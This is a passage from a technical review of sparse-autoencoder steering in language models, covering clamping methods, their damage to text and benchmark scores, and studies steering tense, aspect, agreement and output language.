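| Philosophy latent at −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Random directions at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |

The random directions did about as much damage overall, but rarely of this kind. Their six cases are mostly false alarms. Three are ordinary English, such as "fiscal year (FY)", two are loops, and one resembles a placeholder. None of the seven cases from the three latents is ordinary English.

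To test whether any three latents with real content would have the same effect, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried five other sets of three. They chose latents that are active on practical prompts but unrelated to philosophy, and each set had nearly the same combined length as the original. None of the 360 answers contained placeholders. The detector for broken text flagged 8.3% to 54.2% of the answers, depending on the set, which was more than for the original three. The placeholders therefore seem specific to the original set, although other sets also damage the text.

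Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three latents are jointly necessary for filling sentences with meaningful content, and that the "syntactic skeleton" survives without that content. If so, a model could lose control over what it writes about but keep its grammar. In the toy grammar, by contrast, sentences soon became ungrammatical once the part-of-speech shares changed.

The evidence for this is weak. It comes from seven answers, four of them to the same recipe prompt and two to the tyre prompt. The engine prompt produced repeated phrases but no placeholders. The 95% interval for the rate, 4.8% to 18.7%, assumes that all 72 answers are independent, which they aren't. It also overlaps slightly with the interval for the single latent, 0.2% to 6.0%.

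The recipes may also have kept their layout more than their syntax. A heading, a colon and a list require little grammar, and "Clamp Clamp (CCL)" isn't a sentence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not parse the output. One could test the claim by steering the model on prompts that call for continuous prose, then having annotators judge sentence structure separately from meaning.

"Suppression" is also a misleading term for what happened to the latents. Averaged over whole answers, the philosophy latent's activation was only about 12 higher on introspective prompts than on practical ones. Unless its decoder direction is very long, subtracting 500 at every token doesn't just remove its contribution but pushes the activation far in the opposite direction. Clamping the three latents to zero would test whether the model needs them, and it would probably leave most tokens in a soup recipe unchanged,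 because the recipe contains hardly any philosophy to remove.

In Gemma, strengthening three latents at +200 broke 58.3% of the answers to practical prompts, compared with 1.7% for shifts of the same length in random directions. The recipe filled with words about humans instead of placeholders. Strengthening one latent alone broke no answers at +200, but it broke 38.9% at +400, where the shift is slightly longer than that of the three latents together. Much of the difference between one latent and three may therefore come from the size of the shift.

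In Llama, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared suppressing three latents, suppressing one, and using random directions, all at the same length. On practical prompts, suppressing three latents broke 20.8% of answers and suppressing one broke 12.5%, but each of these conditions had only 24 answers. Word variety fell to 0.30 and 0.27 of normal, respectively. Random directions broke none of 120 answers and kept word variety at 0.90 of normal. In this test, the latents' directions clearly did more damage than random ones, but suppressing three latents was not clearly worse than suppressing one.

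### Losses in general ability

Steered text can read well even when the model has become worse at answering questions. O'Brien and colleagues measured this in 2024 by clamping a refusal latent in Phi-3 Mini and testing the model on unrelated questions from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

| Phi-3 Mini | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
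|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Refusal latent clamped to 10 | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Refusal latent clamped to 12 | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |
| Instruction in the prompt instead | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 halved the GSM8K score and brought the MMLU score close to 25%, which is what guessing would give. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on these benchmarks, so refusals do not explain the drop. On MMLU, the steered model picked answer C far more often than any other.

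Clamping a latent for Western philosophy reduced the scores by similar or larger amounts, so the losses weren't specific to refusals either. In one answer, the model claimed, in a grammatical sentence, that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

O'Brien and colleagues also clamped a refusal latent in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 2.5. MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and TruthfulQA from 68.7% to 64.6%. They don't know what causes these drops. A random-direction control would show how much of each drop is specific to the latent.

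In a study of parts of speech, a clamp can appear harmless in the text and still interfere with much of what the model computes. Running a few hundred multiple-choice questions at each clamp value is a way to check for this that takes little compute, since each question needs only one forward pass.

### Clamping only where the latent is active

One way to limit the damage is to clamp fewer tokens. In a conditional clamp, the experimenter changes a latent only where its value exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

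$$z_i' = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } z_i > \tau \\ z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) used this rule to suppress selected latents in Gemma-2-2B. The basic version, which they credit to Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), has a threshold of zero. They raised the threshold slightly so that fewer tokens would trigger the clamp. In a second version, activity in any selected latent triggers a clamp on one other latent.

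Khoriaty and colleagues tested both versions on 725 MMLU questions about history, geography, human ageing and computer science. Accuracy fell from 57.1% to 55.2% with the first version and to 53.5% with the second, losses of about 14 and 26 questions. The smaller loss could be due to chance. Both are much smaller than the losses in Phi-3 Mini, even though the clamp values were −300 and −500. But they used a different model and different latents, and their main results don't include a clamp applied at every token, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the condition.

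A conditional clamp can't introduce a concept where the latent is inactive, so it wouldn't make a model mention the Eiffel Tower in a list of business ideas. Raising the adjective latent this way would also be of little use in the toy grammar, because the latent would change only on adjectives, where the next word is already a noun. A negative conditional clamp is more informative because it would reverse the adjective signal exactly where the model normally has it. If the second block uses the latent, nouns should then become less likely there.

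### Letting the strength decay

Another option is to steer strongly at first and then let go. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model*, uses a strength that falls with every generated token $t$:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{k}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the starting strength, and $\omega$ and $k$ control how fast the strength falls. Xie also typically rescales the steered activation to its original length. With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the strength falls from 400 at the first token to 119 at the second, 50 at the third and 15 at the fifth.

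Xie tested constant and decaying strengths on maths problems with Gemma 2 models. With a high constant strength, the smaller model wrote "Since Since Since" and stopped solving the problems. With a decaying strength, it could start with a word like "Since" and then reason step by step. The GSM8K scores below count an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
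|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| SAE latent with decaying strength | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| One word added to the prompt | 18.4% | 51.6% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 69.7% |

The added word was "Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one. Adding it worked as well as steering, with a negligible difference of about half a percentage point on 1,319 questions. Xie draws the same comparison. The decaying strength probably avoids breakdown because it does little more than choose the first word or two, then leaves the model almost undisturbed. Xie also appears to report the best exponent for each dataset, 3 for GSM8K and 4 for another set of maths problems, which makes the steering scores slightly too favourable.

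A decaying clamp is a poor choice for measuring part-of-speech shares over whole texts, because most of the words come after the clamp has faded. It suits questions about how a text begins, such as whether a latent can make the model open with a question or a command.

### Tuning a clamp that stays on

If the clamp has to stay on throughout, the tuning results from the Eiffel Tower experiment are the most useful guide. Louapre first compared additive steering with clamping at 8.5 and found that clamping led to more mentions of the tower without making the answers less fluent or relevant. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite for Gemma in AxBench, so neither method is best in general.

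Whether to add or clamp matters once the steered model writes about the Eiffel Tower. The latent may then reach its usual maximum by itself, and adding 8.5 would bring it to about 13, well into the range where Llama produces loops. A clamp keeps it at 8.5. This should mainly improve fluency, but the gain Louapre saw was in mentions of the tower. Louapre suspects, but did not test, that clamping also counteracts other latents that suppress the concept.

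Next, Louapre lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, which makes the model choose probable words more often, and added a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text. Together, these changes reduced repetition and improved fluency without reducing mentions of the tower. Wu and colleagues decided against a repetition penalty in AxBench because it doesn't reflect how people normally use a model.

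A repetition penalty has a more serious drawback in part-of-speech experiments: it discourages words such as "the", "and" and "of" more than most nouns and adjectives, because they recur in any normal text. The penalty could therefore change the part-of-speech shares by itself. It also hides the loops that would show that a clamp is too strong. Any run with a penalty needs an unclamped run with the same penalty for comparison.

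Finally, Louapre tried steering with more latents. A search on Neuronpedia had found 19 for the Eiffel Tower, and Louapre used first two and then eight of them from the middle layers, searching automatically for the best strengths. The answers became a little more fluent and relevant but mentioned the tower slightly less, so the overall score was barely better than with one well-chosen, carefully tuned latent. The latents may be redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination because the ratings vary so much between answers.

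## Steering tense, aspect and output language

In the toy grammar, clamps that changed the proportions of different parts of speech also made the sentences ungrammatical. In natural text, some properties can change while the sentence stays grammatical. For example, "she drove her car", "she drives her car" and "she will drive her car" differ only in tense. Several studies have tried to change such properties by intervening on a model's activations, using either SAE latents or directions learned from labelled sentences.

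### Latents for subject-verb agreement

An English verb matches its subject in number, as in "the parent was" and "the parents were". Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the latents responsible for this agreement in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream.

They worked with pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A latent's effect is the change in $m$ when the latent takes the value it has on the other prompt:

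$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z_i = z_i^{\text{other}}) - m(x)$$

They estimated this for all latents with gradients and kept those with large effects as a circuit, $C$. To test the circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the full model's preference survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything set to its average. On average, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

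This comparison favours the SAEs somewhat, because a node can also be an SAE's whole error vector, which can carry far more information than one latent. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error vectors, the model performed much worse. The average also includes harder cases, such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and a circuit with 86 nodes reached a faithfulness of only 0.21. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), later work found circuits of MLP activations that were as sparse as SAE-based ones.

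Marks and colleagues also ablated a few nodes of the circuit and kept the rest of the model, which eliminated its ability to choose the right verb form. In contrast, ablating the adjective latent in Menon and colleagues' toy grammar changed nothing. One likely reason is that Marks and colleagues selected latents by their effect on the output, while Menon and colleagues selected theirs by what activated them. But Marks and colleagues tested only a single choice between two verb forms, not whether raising a latent would produce good sentences.

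### Clamping number, gender and tense during translation

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) clamped grammatical latents while a model wrote text. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and of Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. For each grammatical concept in each language, they trained a probe and found the 32 latents that most influenced the probe.

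Up to half of these latents were shared across languages. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. In Llama, ablating every latent shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' average performance to 61%, and ablating only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%.

These ablations changed what a probe could detect in the activations, but such a change does not necessarily affect the model's output. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore clamped one latent per concept during translation between English, French, German and Turkish. They picked each latent by hand, set it to a multiple of its maximum activation, and added the reconstruction error back. To avoid degenerate text, they clamped the latent only at the last token in each generation step, leaving most of the prompt untouched.

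They then fed each translation back into the model without a clamp and counted a success if the probe's label had flipped, for example from present to past. They tested 64 examples per setting. Clamping one latent was often enough to flip the label, but for some concepts it often failed. They had to tune the clamp value for each concept and language, and some clamps still produced degenerate text. Some latents with a large effect on the probe had much less effect on the generated text. The adjective latent is an extreme case of this.

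A flipped label doesn't establish that the translation is grammatical, since a probe could detect past tense in an ungrammatical sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues checked for side effects on other concepts and found few. However, they counted as a success every translation in which no other probe's label changed, so a clamp that did nothing would get a perfect score.

### Supervised directions for tense and aspect

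Klerings and colleagues studied sentence generation in more detail, using directions that did not come from an SAE. Besides tense, they steered aspect, which is the difference between "she drives", "she has driven", "she is driving" and "she has been driving".

For a class $w$, such as past tense, the direction is

$$\ell_w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h_w)^{+}\,\mathbb{E}(h_w)}{\|\mathrm{Cov}(h_w)^{+}\,\mathbb{E}(h_w)\|}$$

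where $h_w$ stands for the activations of sentences in that class and $^{+}$ for the pseudo-inverse. The formula takes the average activation and gives less weight to dimensions in which sentences of the class differ from each other.

They compared three ways to steer from a source class $S$ to a target class $T$. In the made-up example below, the source and target directions are at right angles, the strength $\alpha$ is 15, and the activation $h$ has a component of 3 along the source direction.

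| Variant | Steered activation | Source component afterwards | Length of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the target | $h + \alpha\ell_T$ | 3 | 15.0 |
| Add the target, subtract the source | $h + \alpha\ell_T - \alpha\ell_S$ | −12 | 21.2 |
| Add the target, project out the source | $h + \alpha\ell_T - (h\cdot\ell_S)\,\ell_S$ | 0 | 15.3 |

The third variant removes the source direction, much as clamping a latent to zero removes its contribution. Subtracting the source at full strength often made steering worse, by an average of 4% in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Klerings and colleagues suspect that the subtraction changes the activation too much, which fits the longer shift in the example. Projecting out the source mostly avoided this loss, but adding the target alone seems to be sufficient.

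The model did three tasks. In the first, it could write any sentence in response to 83 prompts such as "Generate a single sentence:". In the second, the prompt gave two examples of a sentence followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy a third sentence. In the third, the examples changed the tense or aspect of a sentence, and the model had to make the same change to a new one.

Efficacy is the share of outputs that a probe assigned to the target class and that passed the missing-verb and repetition tests. On open sentences, efficacy for tense was 94% in Llama and 96% in Qwen, but for aspect it was only 66% in Llama and 51% in Qwen. In the two tasks with examples, efficacy ranged from 18% for aspect in both models to 73% for tense in Qwen.

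Part of this drop comes from the conflict between prompt and steering. When the model is copying "I jumped into the lake", the prompt strongly favours "jumped", even if the experimenter steers towards the future. The open task may also have been easier because some of its prompts would have produced the target tense without steering. Klerings and colleagues appear to have kept all 83 of these prompts, but in the tasks with examples they excluded sentences that already had the target tense or aspect. All of these figures are the best from a search over every layer and many strengths, so a setting chosen in advance would probably do worse.

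Tense and aspect directions are nearly at right angles, yet steering one often changed the other. Klerings and colleagues define selectivity as the share of all outputs that have the target tense or aspect and keep the other property unchanged. It averaged below 50%. This result isn't directly comparable to the rare interference that Brinkmann and colleagues report, because they define selectivity differently. If steering changed the aspect of 18 sentences out of 100 and every sentence kept its tense, selectivity would be 18% by the definition of Klerings and colleagues and 100% by that of Brinkmann and colleagues. Dividing the number of selective successes by the number of all successes would separate side effects from failures to produce the target property.

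### Strength, layer and timing

Llama needed steering strengths of 5 to 25, and Qwen needed 100 to 250. The best strength also tended to be higher in deeper layers. Klerings and colleagues attribute both patterns to differences in activation length. In Llama, tense steering worked best at layers 11 to 13 and aspect steering at layers 14 to 19. In Qwen, the best layers for both were between 20 and 24.

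Klerings and colleagues also varied which tokens they steered, on three examples from each task with a fixed answer. In one, Llama had to copy "It is snowing." while they steered towards the past:

| Where they steered | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Only the last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| The last token at every generation step | It was a day |
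| Only the generated token before the verb | It was snowing. |
| The verb tokens as the model generated them | It is snowing. |

Steering at "It", the token before the verb, changes the predicted next word from "is" to "was". Steering at "is" comes too late because the model has already written the present tense. Steering at every step also produces "was", but it continues after the tense is set, and the output no longer mentions snow. Klerings and colleagues found more generally that steering late or for too long can cause topic shifts and degenerate text. Three examples per task are too few to estimate how often this happens.

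A successful change of tense can also alter the meaning. Steering Llama towards the past turned "He has thought about this." into "He had not thought about anything else.", which is grammatical and has the intended tense. Steering aspect in Qwen on open sentences raised perplexity so much that Klerings and colleagues describe the quality as collapsing, so some of the outputs counted in the 51% efficacy may be poor text. Sampling words at random instead of always taking the most probable one did not reliably reduce the damage.

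### Multiplying tense latents

Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) returned to SAE latents in *TenseLoC*, but first looked for where Llama-3.1-8B processes tense in eight languages, including Hindi and Thai. They added noise to the input, restored the original activations at one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct verb recovered. It recovered most when they restored the attention output near layer 16.

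They then multiplied tense latents by 2, 5 or 0.1 at layers 15 and 16, in English and German only. The model had to complete sentences such as "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman" by choosing between "barks", "barked" and "will bark". There were 500 test questions per tense. The table gives the accuracy for some of the settings:

| Target tense | Original model | SAE, latents unchanged | Layer 15, ×5 | Layer 16, ×5 | Both layers, ×2 | Both layers, ×5 |
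|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English past | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| English present | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| English future | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The largest gain was 11 percentage points, for the English present, and it disappeared when the multiplier rose from 2 to 5. Tumurchuluun and colleagues obtained these results with their own SAEs, trained on seven languages. With a public SAE, reconstruction alone lowered accuracy to between 0.09 and 0.14, well below the one in three expected from guessing and too low to test its latents usefully.

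The evidence is mixed for Tumurchuluun and colleagues' conclusion that the English latents also work for the German past and present. At layer 16, accuracy on the German present rose from 0.61 to 0.71 when they doubled the latents, and to 0.72 when they cut the latents to a tenth. A latent that promotes the present tense should not raise accuracy both when it is increased and when it is reduced.

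The task is also weak evidence of how well the model writes. The prompt contains all three verb forms and a word such as "yesterday" that determines the correct one, and the model only has to name a letter. The sentence was already grammatical, so a higher score means only that the model chose the right form more often.

### Changing the output language

Changing the output language changes nearly every word of a text, so it is a harder test of whether steered sentences stay intact. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of interpretability methods, lists controlling the output language among the practical uses of SAE latents. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this steering harms model performance.

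They ran 1,000 sentences in six languages through Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. If $a_{L,i}$ is a latent's median activation over the tokens of sentence $i$ in language $L$, its score for that language is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(a_{L,i} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k \neq L} a_{k,i}\Big)$$

The median is above zero only if the latent is active on about half of the tokens or more, so this score favours latents that stay active throughout a text. The steering was additive and used the score as its strength, so the shift matched the latent's usual difference between languages instead of being several times its maximum.

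In the main test, the models had to translate English sentences into an unnamed "target language", which steering was supposed to determine. For the prompting method, the prompt named the language instead. A third method changed individual neurons associated with a language. The table averages the results over German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

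| Model | Prompting: right language, BLEU | Neurons: right language, BLEU | SAE latent: right language, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98%, 30.9 | 5%, 0.9 | 96%, 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97%, 34.8 | 25%, 5.4 | 91%, 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95%, 30.7 | 45%, 11.2 | 91%, 14.8 |

SAE steering set the output language almost as reliably as prompting did, but with less than half the BLEU score. Zwirner and colleagues attribute the lower scores to text that the models added after a largely correct translation. One French translation ended in a long string of "2.2.2.2". Rescoring the outputs without this extra text would show how much of the gap it explains.

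It may not explain all of it. A printed German translation begins "Auf Montag, Wissenschaftler", which puts German words in English order. Correct German would begin with "Am Montag", followed directly by the verb. A prompted model might make the same mistake, so checking this would require comparing the grammatical errors in both sets of translations.

Latents from later layers worked best, except for Chinese in Llama. *LinguaMap* (2026) also places control of the output language in the upper layers, separate from the reasoning needed for the task. Raising the steering strength by 50% improved language accuracy without lowering BLEU, while halving it sharply reduced both.

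Zwirner and colleagues also gave Llama 100 questions per language. The passage and question were in English, and the answer was supposed to be in another language. A second language model judged whether the answers were correct.

| Answer language | Method | In the right language | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of those in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
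| German | Prompting | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| German | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Spanish | Prompting | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| Chinese | Prompting | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Combining steering with prompting worked best overall, mainly because the model then nearly always used the right language. Among answers in the right language, steering alone scored 4 to 7 points below prompting. Steering may slightly lower scores, but the prompted scores are based on only 20 to 36 answers per language, so the difference could also be chance.

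### Why tense can change more safely than word class

These studies are consistent with the idea that grammaticality fell in the toy grammar because the clamps made words more likely in positions where the grammar does not allow them. This is an inference, because none of the studies steered both tense and word class in the same model.

Tense can vary at only a few points in a sentence, mainly at its verbs. A constant push towards the past can change "is" to "was" at those points, and either form is grammatical. At most other words, tense makes no difference to what may follow. By contrast, clamping the adjective latent promotes nouns at every position, even where a noun is ungrammatical. Clamping a language latent is also safer, because the latent is normally active throughout a text and a push towards German doesn't require any particular word class.

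Number falls between these cases and would make a good test in a large model. If a plural latent is clamped while the model writes a whole sentence, the model can make both the subject and the verb plural, which keeps the sentence grammatical. If the prompt already contains "The parent near the cars", the same clamp can only succeed by making the model write "were", which is an error. If the inference is right, the clamp should damage grammaticality far more in the second case, even at the same strength.

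Menon and colleagues could test this directly by giving every verb in the toy grammar a past and a present form and allowing both everywhere. They could then train an SAE with their causal loss, look for a tense latent, and clamp it at every token. The share of past forms should rise while the sentences stay grammatical. If grammaticality fell anyway, illegal positions could not fully explain the drop, and unnatural activations would become a more likely cause.
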